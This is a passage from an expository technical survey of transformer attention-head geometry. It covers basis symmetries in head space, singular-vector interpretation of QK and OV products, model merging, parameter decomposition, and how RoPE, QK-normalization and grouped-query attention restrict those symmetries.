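4. Keep the pairings fixed and learn the rotation, the scale, M and N by gradient descent, using the loss of a randomly chosen average of the two models at each training step.

To keep M invertible during training, Li and Shen write it as an orthogonal matrix times a positive definite one. They transform both models, each with its own matrices, so neither has to move all the way to the other. This adds no new freedom, because changing the bases of two heads by M_A and M_B has the same effect on their average as changing only one of them by M_A⁻¹ M_B. Transforming both models still lowered the barrier, from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M, which Li and Shen attribute to easier optimization.

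Li and Shen used published pairs of models. In each pair of Pythia language models, one was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version without duplicates. The two 1.8-billion-parameter models from Hugging Face were trained on different text collections. They learned the transformations for the language models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured barriers on its test set. For the image models, they used ImageNet. The barrier here is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the two models.

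| Model | Unaligned | Weight matching | Learned matching (2025 method) | Li and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (images) | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
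| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

A barrier is easier to judge as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. The two Pythia-6.9B models each have a perplexity of about 13. Averaging their weights gives a model with a perplexity of 558 without alignment and 15.7 with it. For OLMo-7B, perplexity still rises from about 11 to 52 after alignment. Li and Shen suggest that the barrier depends on training data, initialization and optimization as well as model size.

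Weight matching barely lowered the barriers on these models and raised some of them, so comparing products was not enough on its own. Leaving out the learned M and N raised the barrier from 0.82 to 1.48 for ViT-Base and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. For Pythia-160M, the whole increase came from leaving out N, and leaving out M made no difference.

The models merge less well than their low barriers on WikiText suggest. A tenth of the way along the path, the aligned Pythia-6.9B mixture has a perplexity of 9.7, better than either original model, which suggests that the transformations also fitted WikiText rather than only aligning the weights. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the original Pythia-1B answers 84% correctly, the unaligned average 36% and the aligned average 64%. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, the corresponding accuracies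 are 71%, 54% and 56%, so alignment recovered only 2 of the 17 points lost. Li and Shen acknowledge the gap and suggest that learning the transformations on more text might narrow it.

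## Reading the products through their singular vectors

The standard form gives each head definite coordinates, but TransformerLens offers it with no more than a hope that they will be interpretable. Some researchers go further and treat the singular vectors of the two products as the meaningful parts of a head. Putting the SVD of the QK product into the score of token j for token i splits the score into separate terms:

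x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

A term is large only if the query token's vector has a large component along u_k and the key token's vector has a large component along v_k. In the running example, one pair of directions contributes 96% of the score of 12. The OV product splits the same way.

M and N do not affect these directions, because they do not affect the products. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pairs of directions for each product, which gives a short list of candidates for the features the head uses.

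Interpretability researchers began reading GPT-2's OV products this way in 2022. Multiplying an output direction u_k by the unembedding W_U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens often shared a theme. The method needs only the weights. Deleting a single direction mainly affected tokens with related meanings, but changing the model's final output was surprisingly hard, apparently because several layers do similar work.

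A list of related words is weak evidence by itself. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique, applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. The resulting directions also tend to group related words, with no neural network involved.

Later studies looked at what the singular vectors do when a model runs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that heads in different layers communicate through low-rank subspaces defined by singular vectors. Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed that each pair of singular vectors of a QK product in a vision transformer is a pair of interacting features. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) reported that one head can perform several independent computations, and that intervening along a single direction can strengthen or suppress them. Franco and Crovella (2024, 2025) used singular vectors to trace which heads pass information to which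 others.

All of these studies assumed that a head's singular vectors line up with features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when and why this should happen, focusing on the QK product.

### A toy model with visible features

Nobody knows in advance which directions a real language model uses for its features, so Franco and colleagues built a small model whose feature directions they could see. It has 20 features, each a learned direction in a 10-dimensional space. In any token, each feature is either absent or present with a random strength between 0 and 1, and the token's vector is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength.

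The model learns two tasks at once. One part learns to recover the strengths of all 20 features from the token's vector. The other part is an attention head, which compares one query token with several key tokens. The head's target comes from a table T, where T_ij is how much the score should rise when feature i is present in the query token and feature j in the key token, scaled by their strengths. The training loss is the error in the recovered strengths plus a constant λ times the mismatch between the head's attention pattern and the target pattern.

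Without the head, the features formed 10 opposite pairs, one per dimension. Franco and colleagues then made the head attend to a single combination, feature A in the query token and feature B in the key token. After training, the QK product had one large singular value, whose query-side direction matched A and whose key-side direction matched B. A and B had also become perpendicular to all the other features.

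The score of B for A must be high, so W_QK B must have a large component along A. The other features must score low against B, so W_QK B should have little component along them. W_QK therefore maps B roughly onto the direction of A, and by the same argument W_QKᵀ maps A roughly onto the direction of B. A pair of singular vectors has this property, which explains the alignment.

Alignment also occurred with many pairs. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, with target values falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features matched singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the targets. In a smaller run with four pairs, the pair with the highest target aligned first. The singular vectors tended to move first, and the features then turned to match them.

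With four pairs and default settings, the average cosine between a feature and its singular vector was at least 0.997 over five random starts. Alignment was less reliable when features were rare (present in at most 4% of tokens) or when λ was at either end of the range tested. When the head had only four dimensions for the four pairs, two of the pairs had a cosine of 0.24.

How a head handles more pairs of query and key features than it has dimensions matters for real models. With a head dimension of 5 and up to 10 pairs, the strongest pairs each kept their own singular direction, and the weakest all shared the last one. The head then cannot tell the features in that group apart, so it can match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another.

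### What the theorems require

Franco and colleagues also proved four theorems. The first three assume that the features are fixed, only the head is trained, and there is one feature pair of interest. Let the columns of F be the features that can occur in query tokens, the columns of G those that can occur in key tokens, and f_1 and g_1 the pair of interest. Each feature is a unit vector, and each token is the sum of a random selection of them.

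The head learns to copy a target head whose QK product is

α a bᵀ,  where a = (F Fᵀ)⁻¹ f_1 and b = (G Gᵀ)⁻¹ g_1

with α a positive constant. This is the least-squares solution to the demand that f_1 and g_1 should score α together and every other combination 0. The first theorem states that the trained head's product equals the target's. Its rank is therefore 1, but only because the target has rank 1 by construction. The more informative result is that its singular vectors point along a and b, which generally differ from f_1 and g_1.

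Suppose the query features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head should respond only to the first. With these features as the columns of F, F Fᵀ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which gives a = (F Fᵀ)⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.75). This direction is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so it detects the first feature without responding to the second. Someone who took it for the first feature itself would be wrong by 37 degrees.

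The second theorem gives exact alignment if the features are spread evenly over all directions, meaning that F Fᵀ and G Gᵀ are multiples of the identity. The third allows small deviations. Suppose the sum of the features' squared components along any direction is within a fraction e of its average, for both F and G. The angle θ between each singular vector and its feature then satisfies

sin θ < τ / (1 − τ),  with τ = 4e² + 4e

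The angle is below about 15 degrees for e = 0.05 and below about 52 degrees for e = 0.1. Above e ≈ 0.11, the bound no longer limits the angle. The guarantee therefore covers only features that are spread very evenly, although real alignment could be better than this worst case.

The fourth theorem reverses the setting by keeping the head fixed, with one pair of features already aligned, and letting a second pair move. It adds a penalty for overlap between the key features, which stands in for the cost of confusing two features when recovering their strengths. If some perpendicular arrangement gives the lowest possible attention loss, the best solution is perpendicular. None of the theorems covers a head and its features learning together, as they do in the toy model, or several heads sharing one residual stream.

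### The test on Pythia and GPT-2

In a real model, Franco and colleagues could test only a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature matches one singular vector, only a few terms in the sum over k should be large. They measured this on the relative attention, the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

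They followed Pythia-160M through its training checkpoints, using a prompt about Simon and Andrew that should end with "Andrew". They examined 12 heads that earlier work had identified as important for this task. At the start of training, many terms contributed to the relative attention. By the end, a few terms contributed most of it in many of the heads, but not all. Low rank alone does not explain the change, because randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the effect.

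They also counted the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. This number was typically between one and four for Pythia, and it was also small for most of the GPT-2 heads they examined. The count can make the result look cleaner than it is because some terms are negative, so a few large positive terms can reach the total while many others cancel out.

This is moderate evidence. The Pythia result comes from one prompt and from heads chosen because they matter for the task. Pythia also uses RoPE, which inserts a rotation between the two factors, so W_QK alone does not fully determine its scores. A sparse sum also does not show what its large terms represent. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may align with directions that are merely over-represented among the features, but they note that earlier studies found many of the directions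 interpretable and some causally important.

### Perpendicular directions

The SVD cannot return features that are not perpendicular, as the earlier example of a head reading two such features showed. The toy model partly addresses this problem, since the features its head used became perpendicular during training, but it has only one head. GPT-2 small's 144 heads share a residual stream with at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may represent many more features than that. Franco and colleagues leave open how features are divided among several heads. A feature may also occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and a group of singular vectors could span that subspace even if no single vector matches the feature.

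### Nearly equal singular values

When two singular values are equal, the SVD does not determine their directions. Suppose both equal σ. The two terms then add up to

σ (u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ) = σ [u_1 u_2] [v_1 v_2]ᵀ

where [u_1 u_2] is the matrix with these two columns. Any 2 × 2 rotation R satisfies R Rᵀ = I, so it can go in the middle:

σ [u_1 u_2] R Rᵀ [v_1 v_2]ᵀ

Grouping R with the u's and Rᵀ with the v's gives new directions, such as

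u_1′ = cos θ · u_1 + sin θ · u_2  and  v_1′ = cos θ · v_1 + sin θ · v_2

These vectors are as valid as the old ones for any angle θ. Only the plane spanned by the two u's and the plane spanned by the two v's are fixed.

Singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal, as the earlier example of a near tie showed. The smaller the gap between the values, the further a small change to the matrix can turn the vectors. For example, in the matrix with rows (σ + g, 0) and (0, σ), replacing both zeros with a small number ε turns the singular vectors by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2ε/g. When ε = 0.01, they turn by about 0.6 degrees if the gap g is 1, but by about 32 degrees if g is 0.01.

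A steadily falling spectrum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 64 singular values fell by a constant ratio, with the first 16 times the last, neighbouring values would differ by about 4%. A disturbance 1% of their size would then rotate the directions of two neighbours by about 12 degrees. Interpreting the space spanned by directions with close singular values, rather than each direction separately, avoids reading meaning into an arbitrary choice of axes.

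If a head used two feature pairs equally strongly, it would have two equal singular values, and its SVD could return mixtures of the features even if they were perpendicular. The toy model does not test this case, because each pair had a different target value.

### Ordinary length in the residual stream

The SVD ranks directions by how much the matrix stretches a vector of length 1, and its singular vectors are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. If the whole residual stream is rotated, the singular vectors rotate with it. Stretching the stream along one axis, with a compensating change in the weights that read from it, would give different singular vectors. Layer normalization provides some reason to prefer ordinary length, because it rescales each vector according to its length, so such stretching is not an exact symmetry of the model.

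A direction with a small singular value can still matter a great deal if the residual vectors have large components along it. In Pythia, the directions that contributed most to relative attention often had some of the smallest singular values, so the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much its direction matters on actual text.

The formula in the first theorem suggests a correction. Multiplying the trained product on both sides by the matrices that describe the spread of the features gives

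F Fᵀ · W_QK · G Gᵀ = α f_1 g_1ᵀ

whose singular vectors are exactly f_1 and g_1. In the two-dimensional example, F Fᵀ turns (1, −0.75) back into (1, 0). The features of a real model are unknown, but under the theorem's assumptions F Fᵀ is proportional to the covariance of the query tokens' vectors, which a researcher can measure. The result then depends on the text used for the measurement, whereas the plain SVD needs only the weights.

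### Learning the parts of the weights

The alternative is to learn a set of directions instead of computing them from the SVD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a small language model at the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

which they call subcomponents. Each one reads along V_c and writes along U_c, like a term of an SVD. However, the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the rank of the matrix.

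Many such sums exist for any matrix, so the training objective determines which one is learned. For every token, a separate network predicts how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. The method then weakens or removes pieces marked as unimportant, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same. Further penalties favour using few pieces on any token and discourage pieces that are important too often. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the method to an SVD that allows more parts than the rank and takes into account what later layers do with the result.

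Their model has four layers, 67 million parameters and six heads per layer with d_head = 128. The decomposition ended with about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Doubling or quadrupling the number of pieces available hardly changed how many the method used.

In the attention layers, they decompose W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O separately, each for all six heads at once. The QK product of one head follows by multiplying the sums for W_Q and W_K:

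W_QK = Σ_c Σ_c′ V_Q,c (U_Q,c · U_K,c′) V_K,c′ᵀ

where U_Q,c and U_K,c′ are the parts that belong to that head. Because the model uses RoPE, the actual calculation also places a rotation between the two U vectors, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

This sum allows any query piece to interact with any key piece, whereas an SVD pairs each query direction with only one key direction. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces in the second layer. One query piece, important on nearly every token, interacts with a key piece that is also nearly always important to produce attention to recent tokens. The same query piece interacts with another key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, which produces attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A more specialized query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and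 interacts with one key piece for "it" and another that responds mainly to "there".

Many pieces also span several heads. Removing the query piece for recent tokens reduced attention to those tokens. Removing its interaction with the matching key piece reduced that attention in every head that had attended to them substantially. An SVD of one head's product would show only that head's part of this behaviour.

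The decomposition is far from exact. When the predicted importances set the strength of every piece, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute. The decomposition is also fragile when an optimizer searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. The divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues consider complete robustness neither necessary nor desirable, but say the decomposition should be more robust than it is.

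### Do the learned pieces depend on the factors?

The method starts from the stored factors, so its pieces might seem to depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates in head space. The algebra suggests that most of what matters does not. If W_K becomes M W_K, each piece U Vᵀ becomes (M U) Vᵀ. The direction V, which reads from the residual stream, stays the same. Query pieces change from U to M⁻ᵀ U, so every interaction between a query piece and a key piece keeps its value:

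(M⁻ᵀ U_Q) · (M U_K) = U_Q · U_K

In the running example, the rows of W_K give two pieces with U = (1, 0) and (0, 1). The earlier change of basis turns these into (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it turns the two query vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, −1) and (0, 1). The four dot products are still 1, 0, 0 and 1. Removing a piece has the same effect on the scores in both bases. With RoPE, the argument holds for every M that the rotations allow, and the same is true of N for values and outputs.

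Parts of the training procedure depend on the basis. One penalty is the squared size of what the pieces fail to reproduce, and M changes this size unless that remainder is zero. The network that predicts importances takes the model's hidden activations as input, and M also changes any of these that lie in head space. Two equivalent models might therefore yield different pieces. Decomposing a model and a copy with randomly changed bases would show how large the effect is.

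The basis also affects one kind of evidence for pieces that span heads. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked at the size of each piece's weights in each head and found that the weights were rarely confined to one head. Rescaling one head's keys through M would change that head's apparent share of every key piece, but not its attention. They treat these sizes as only suggestive and rely on the interaction strengths and the removal experiments, neither of which depends on M.

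## When the architecture restricts the choice of basis

In GPT-2, M can be any invertible matrix because the queries and keys go straight from the weight matrices to the dot product. Many later models rotate the queries and keys according to position, scale them to a standard length, or make several heads share one set of keys. Each of these changes rules out some choices of M, so parts of head space have a meaning that they lack in GPT-2.

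### Rotary position embedding

RoPE gives a head information about the distance between two tokens. Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Phi-3, Falcon 3 and Mistral all use it, according to *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei et al., 2025).

For a token at position t, RoPE rotates the m-th pair of query coordinates and the m-th pair of key coordinates by the angle tθ_m, so each pair turns at its own speed. With d_head = 64, the usual speeds are θ_m = 10000^(−m/32) for m = 0 to 31. The fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token, and the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn.

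Let R(t) be the 64 × 64 matrix that applies all 32 rotations for position t. The score of token j for token i becomes

(R(i) W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R(j) W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i)ᵀ R(j) W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K x_j

with Δ = j − i. Turning back by i steps and forward by j steps amounts to turning by j − i steps, so only the distance matters. The usual change of basis now gives

(M⁻ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ R(Δ) (M W_K) = W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ R(Δ) M W_K

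In GPT-2, M⁻¹ is next to M and cancels it, but here R(Δ) separates them. If the factors have full rank, the new expression equals the old one at every distance Δ only if M commutes with the rotation, that is, R(Δ) M = M R(Δ).

The running example uses one pair of coordinates, with query (3, 1) and key (3, 3). The table compares two choices of M at distance 0 and at a distance that rotates the key a quarter turn relative to the query.

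| Rows of M | Query | Key | Score at distance 0 | Score after a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | 12 | −6 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | (3, −2) | (6, 3) | 12 | −21 |
| (0, −2), (2, 0) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−6, 6) | 12 | −6 |

The shear in the second row changes this head's attention, although it changes nothing in GPT-2. The matrix in the third row rotates the keys by 90 degrees and doubles them, and it does not change either score.

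Inside a pair, the only allowed changes of basis are rotations, scalings, and combinations of the two. A rotation by α equals cos α times the identity plus sin α times the quarter turn J, which has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). A 2 × 2 matrix M therefore commutes with such rotations only if it commutes with J. If M has rows (p, q) and (r, s), comparing the entries of MJ and JM gives s = p and q = −r. M then has rows (p, −r) and (r, p), which is a rotation combined with a scaling by √(p² + r²).

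M cannot mix two pairs that turn at different speeds, because no fixed nonzero matrix can map a vector turning at one speed to a vector turning at another for every distance. Each pair therefore contributes two free numbers, an angle and a scale. For d_head = 64, the freedom on the query-key side falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) both derive this count. Yao and colleagues add that pairs with equal speeds can still mix, so the count assumes that all the speeds differ.

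This derivation requires the score formula to stay the same for any two input vectors. In a running model, however, a token at distance 0 only scores itself, so the score xᵀ W_QK x depends only on the symmetric part of W_QK, the average of the matrix and its transpose. Tran and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper that this allows no extra freedom, provided that the factors have full rank and no two heads in a layer give the same scores at every distance. Under those conditions, if two RoPE layers compute the same function, their heads are related by an M of the restricted kind and an arbitrary N.

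They conclude that RoPE lets the same number of weights represent more functions, and offer this as a reason for its popularity. The effect is small. In a head of GPT-2's size, the head's function depends on 4,032 more independent parameters with RoPE, about 2% of the head's weights. Being able to represent more functions also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be better.

### What stays free

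Because N remains unrestricted, a head of GPT-2's size with RoPE would have 4,096 + 64 = 4,160 free dimensions instead of 8,192. If only rotations of head space are allowed, the head has 2,016 free angles for its values and 32 for its queries and keys. *GaugeQuant* leaves the query-key side unchanged because 32 angles are too few to help with quantization.

The 64 remaining dimensions are enough to make lengths and angles in head space unreliable. For example, the four-coordinate keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first two coordinates of every key by 3 and dividing the first two coordinates of every query by 3 changes no score at any distance. But the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8.

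Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory in long texts by discarding stored keys, using the cosine similarity between them. Two versions of a model that make identical predictions can discard different keys. The replacement that they propose is

d(k_1, k_2)² = (k_1 − k_2)ᵀ Ω (k_1 − k_2)

where Ω is the average of q qᵀ over the model's queries. This is the average squared change in the score when one key takes the place of the other. M cancels out of it, with or without RoPE.

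### A product for every distance

With RoPE, W_QK alone no longer determines the attention scores. The products-only view can still hold if the single product is replaced with the family of matrices W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K, one for each distance Δ. Yao and colleagues identify this family as the basis-independent object, and every permitted M cancels from each matrix in it.

The family is simpler than it looks. Let W_Q,m and W_K,m be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to pair m. Splitting each rotation into its cosine and sine parts gives

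W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K = Σ_m [cos(Δθ_m) S_m + sin(Δθ_m) T_m]

S_m = W_Q,mᵀ W_K,m  and  T_m = W_Q,mᵀ J W_K,m

For d_head = 64, these are 64 matrices of rank at most 2. Together they determine the score at every distance, and none of them depends on the remaining choice of M. So we can meaningfully ask how much of a score passes through pair 5, but not how much passes through one coordinate of that pair, because M can rotate the two coordinates into each other.

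Setting Δ = 0 leaves the sum of the S_m, which is W_QK. A singular value decomposition or a composition score computed from W_QK in a Llama model therefore describes the scores that tokens would get at distance 0. It is a good guide for slow pairs and short distances but a poor one for fast pairs. The Projection Kernel still applies because it compares only subspaces, and every member of the family reads keys from the space spanned by the rows of W_K.

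### How much a head's scores can depend on distance

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, built a measure that respects this smaller freedom. It compares the part of the product that changes with distance to the part that does not:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_QK‖²

The average is over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length. These distances double because the speeds of the pairs are also spaced by a constant ratio. If ρ is 0, none of the head's scores depends on which of these distances separates the tokens, whatever the input.

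Both norms can be computed from d_head × d_head matrices alone. For a quarter turn in the running example, the squared numerator is 143 and the squared denominator is 57, so that distance contributes 143/57 ≈ 2.5 to the average. ρ is invariant under a permitted M but not under a general one, so it is meaningful only for models with RoPE.

The speed of the pairs that a head uses largely determines ρ. If a head uses only pair m, and its two query rows are perpendicular and equally long, each term in the average is 2 − 2 cos(Δθ_m). With d_head = 64 and a context of 4,096 tokens, ρ is about 1.9 for the fastest pair and 0.03 for the slowest.

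Bento compared ρ with each head's induction score, which measures how strongly the head behaves as an induction head on repeated random sequences. An induction head has to find its match at any distance, so its attention scores should depend little on distance. The table gives the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score and the range of ρ that contains the ten strongest induction heads.

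| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation | Ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The relationship holds in all four models, and ρ can be computed without running any text through them. Bento interprets ρ as a head's capacity to use position, not its actual use, and concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations fit this interpretation but are too weak to establish that a low ρ is necessary, especially in Mistral-7B, where the ten strongest heads spread over almost a third of the range.

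He also acknowledges that adding the same number to all the scores in a row changes ρ but not the attention pattern, because the softmax removes it, which is a weakness in the definition. He expects weight decay to keep components that don't affect the pattern small. The four models have no biases, and the measure ignores the OV product.

YaRN adjusts RoPE's rotations so that a model can handle longer texts, but it damages performance on texts the model could already handle. In a preliminary test on Mistral-7B, Bento applied YaRN only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ.

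| Heads changed | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| Half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Changing half the heads did less damage than changing all of them, but this could happen with almost any half, and the comparison does not include a randomly chosen one. It also covers only texts within the model's original context length, so it does not test whether the method helps with longer texts.

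### Normalized queries and keys

Scores can grow very large during training, which pushes the softmax towards attending to a single token and can make training unstable. Some models prevent this by scaling each query and key to a standard size before the dot product. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, give the usual formula, which for a key is

k̂ = γ_k ⊙ k / rms(k)

where rms(k) is the root of the average squared coordinate, γ_k is a vector of learned gains, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Queries get the same treatment with gains γ_q.

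If all the gains are 1, q̂ · k̂ is d_head times the cosine of the angle between q and k. In the running example, the shear M lowers this cosine from 0.89 to 0.50. The normalized score would fall from 1.79 to 0.99, so M would no longer leave the head's function unchanged.

Multiplying the keys by A and the queries by B preserves every cosine only if A = aO and B = bO, where O is an orthogonal matrix and a and b are positive numbers. Whenever q and k are perpendicular, Bq and Ak must be perpendicular too, so qᵀBᵀAk = 0. The vector BᵀAk is then perpendicular to everything that is perpendicular to k, which makes it a multiple of k. This can hold for every k only if BᵀA is a multiple of the identity. The cosines then stay the same only if A scales the length of every vector by the same factor, so A = aO, and B must be a positive multiple of the same O.

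For d_head = 64, O has 2,016 free dimensions. Normalization also adds a freedom that GPT-2 lacks, because a and b need not cancel. Multiplying W_K by 100 and leaving W_Q alone changes nothing, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that code adds to prevent division by zero, so the size of W_QK is no longer meaningful.

The products-only view now needs three products for the score instead of one. The cosine for residual vectors x and y is

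xᵀ W_QᵀW_K y / √(xᵀ W_QᵀW_Q x · yᵀ W_KᵀW_K y)

The matrices W_QᵀW_Q and W_KᵀW_K determine the singular values of W_Q and W_K. In GPT-2, we can't infer anything about what a head does from a few large singular values in W_K. But in a head with normalized keys, the ratios between these singular values affect the head's behaviour.

Learned gains restrict the basis further and can single out individual coordinates. They enter the score only through the products γ_q,m γ_k,m, one for each coordinate, which form a diagonal matrix D. Any change of basis has to preserve D as well as the lengths. If the entries of D all differ in size, the argument that fixes the directions of an SVD leaves only sign flips, so each coordinate of a query is determined up to its sign. If the model also uses RoPE, the two coordinates of a pair must flip together.

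According to Han and colleagues, all heads in a layer share the same gains in common implementations, so the 17th coordinate, for example, has the same gain in every head. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) describes this arrangement for the keys of T5Gemma 2, a Google language model. How much the gains restrict the choice of basis depends on how far apart training drives them. If they all stay nearly equal, rotating the coordinates changes the scores only slightly.

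The evidence for normalization is about training rather than interpretation. Han and colleagues trained two 400-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, one with normalization and one that instead scaled down the weights when scores grew too large. The normalized model had a lower loss and a higher average accuracy on standard tests (46.3% against 44.8%).

### Keys and values shared by several heads

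In grouped-query attention, each group of heads has only one M and one N, because its heads share their keys and values. Morrow calculates the free dimensions for Llama 2 70B, which has 64 query heads per layer in 8 groups, with d_head = 128. If every head had its own keys, the query-key side would have 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 free dimensions per layer. Grouping reduces this to 8 × 128² = 131,072. The model also uses RoPE, and Morrow's formula for grouping and RoPE together gives 8 × 128 = 1,024. The value side still has 131,072 free dimensions.

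Sharing keys makes some comparisons between heads possible. In GPT-2, adding a query from head 3 to a query from head 7 gives a meaningless vector, because each head has its own coordinates. Heads in a group use the same keys, so the sum of two heads' queries produces the sum of their scores. They also read their keys from the same subspace of the residual stream, so a measure that depends only on that subspace, such as the Projection Kernel for K-composition, gives them all the same value.

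Aligning two models requires using the same rotation for every head in a group. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) fits one rotation per group to bring the group's query matrices and shared key matrix as close as possible to those of the other model. The fit allows any rotation of head space, which preserves the attention scores exactly without RoPE. With RoPE, a rotation that mixes coordinate pairs would change the scores.

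Multi-head latent attention, which the DeepSeek models use, combines several of these restrictions. Han and colleagues describe a version with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, where each head has 128 coordinates that RoPE does not rotate and 64 that it does. M can be any invertible matrix on the first 128. On the other 64, it has only 64 free parameters, which must be the same for every head in a layer because the heads share the rotated part of the keys. M cannot mix the two parts, so this architecture separates a head's positional coordinates from the rest.

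### Large values in the slow pairs

A restriction on M allows training to give certain coordinates a special role, but does not require it. Jin and colleagues found that training does this in models with RoPE. For each head, they measured the size of each query coordinate as the square root of its summed squares over all tokens in a text, and did the same for the keys. They called a coordinate massive if its size was more than five times the average for that head.

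In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and the other RoPE models tested, the queries and keys had massive coordinates, but the values did not. The massive coordinates lay in the pairs that RoPE rotates slowly, and they had similar indices in different heads. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba, which do not use RoPE, showed no such concentration.

Agreement between heads would be surprising in GPT-2, where each head has its own M. In models with RoPE, agreement is expected because pair 30 rotates at the same speed in every head. Jin and colleagues also found two matching clusters, one in each half of the coordinates. They attribute this to RoPE's pairing of coordinates, which supports treating the pair, rather than the single coordinate, as the relevant unit.

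The remaining freedom in M cannot explain the pattern. It can make a pair's keys ten times larger only by making its queries ten times smaller, so the product of the two sizes stays the same. Here both are large in the same slow region. An optimizer that treats each weight separately might also favour single coordinates, but that would not explain the preference for slow pairs.

The rotation itself cannot produce the concentration, because it preserves the length of every pair. Jin and colleagues found nearly the same pattern before and after applying the rotation, and concluded that the pattern develops during training. Their evidence that RoPE causes the pattern comes mostly from comparing finished models, which differ in many other ways. The closest comparison is between GPT-Neo, which doesn't use RoPE, and GPT-NeoX, which does, but these also differ in size. Training the same model with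 and without RoPE would be a cleaner test.

Jin and colleagues tested what the massive values do by replacing the largest entry of each query and key with the average value while the model read its prompt. The table shows the percentage accuracy before and after this change on maths word problems (GSM8K), judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) and facts about cities.

| Model | GSM8K | IMDB | Cities |
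|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Replacing the smallest entries instead changed the scores by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter for understanding the text in the prompt and much less for recalling facts from training. The first two columns may overstate this. Guessing would get about half of the film reviews right, so an accuracy of 1.8% suggests the model no longer gave usable answers. The control is also mild, because replacing a small entry with the average usually changes the vector less than replacing the largest one.

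The experiment shows that much of the head's computation depends on the massive coordinates. The products-only view can express this without mentioning coordinates of head space, because large queries and keys in pair m make the terms with S_m and T_m large. In a slow pair, cos(Δθ_m) stays close to 1 over hundreds of tokens, so these terms depend mainly on the content of the two tokens and hardly on the distance between them.

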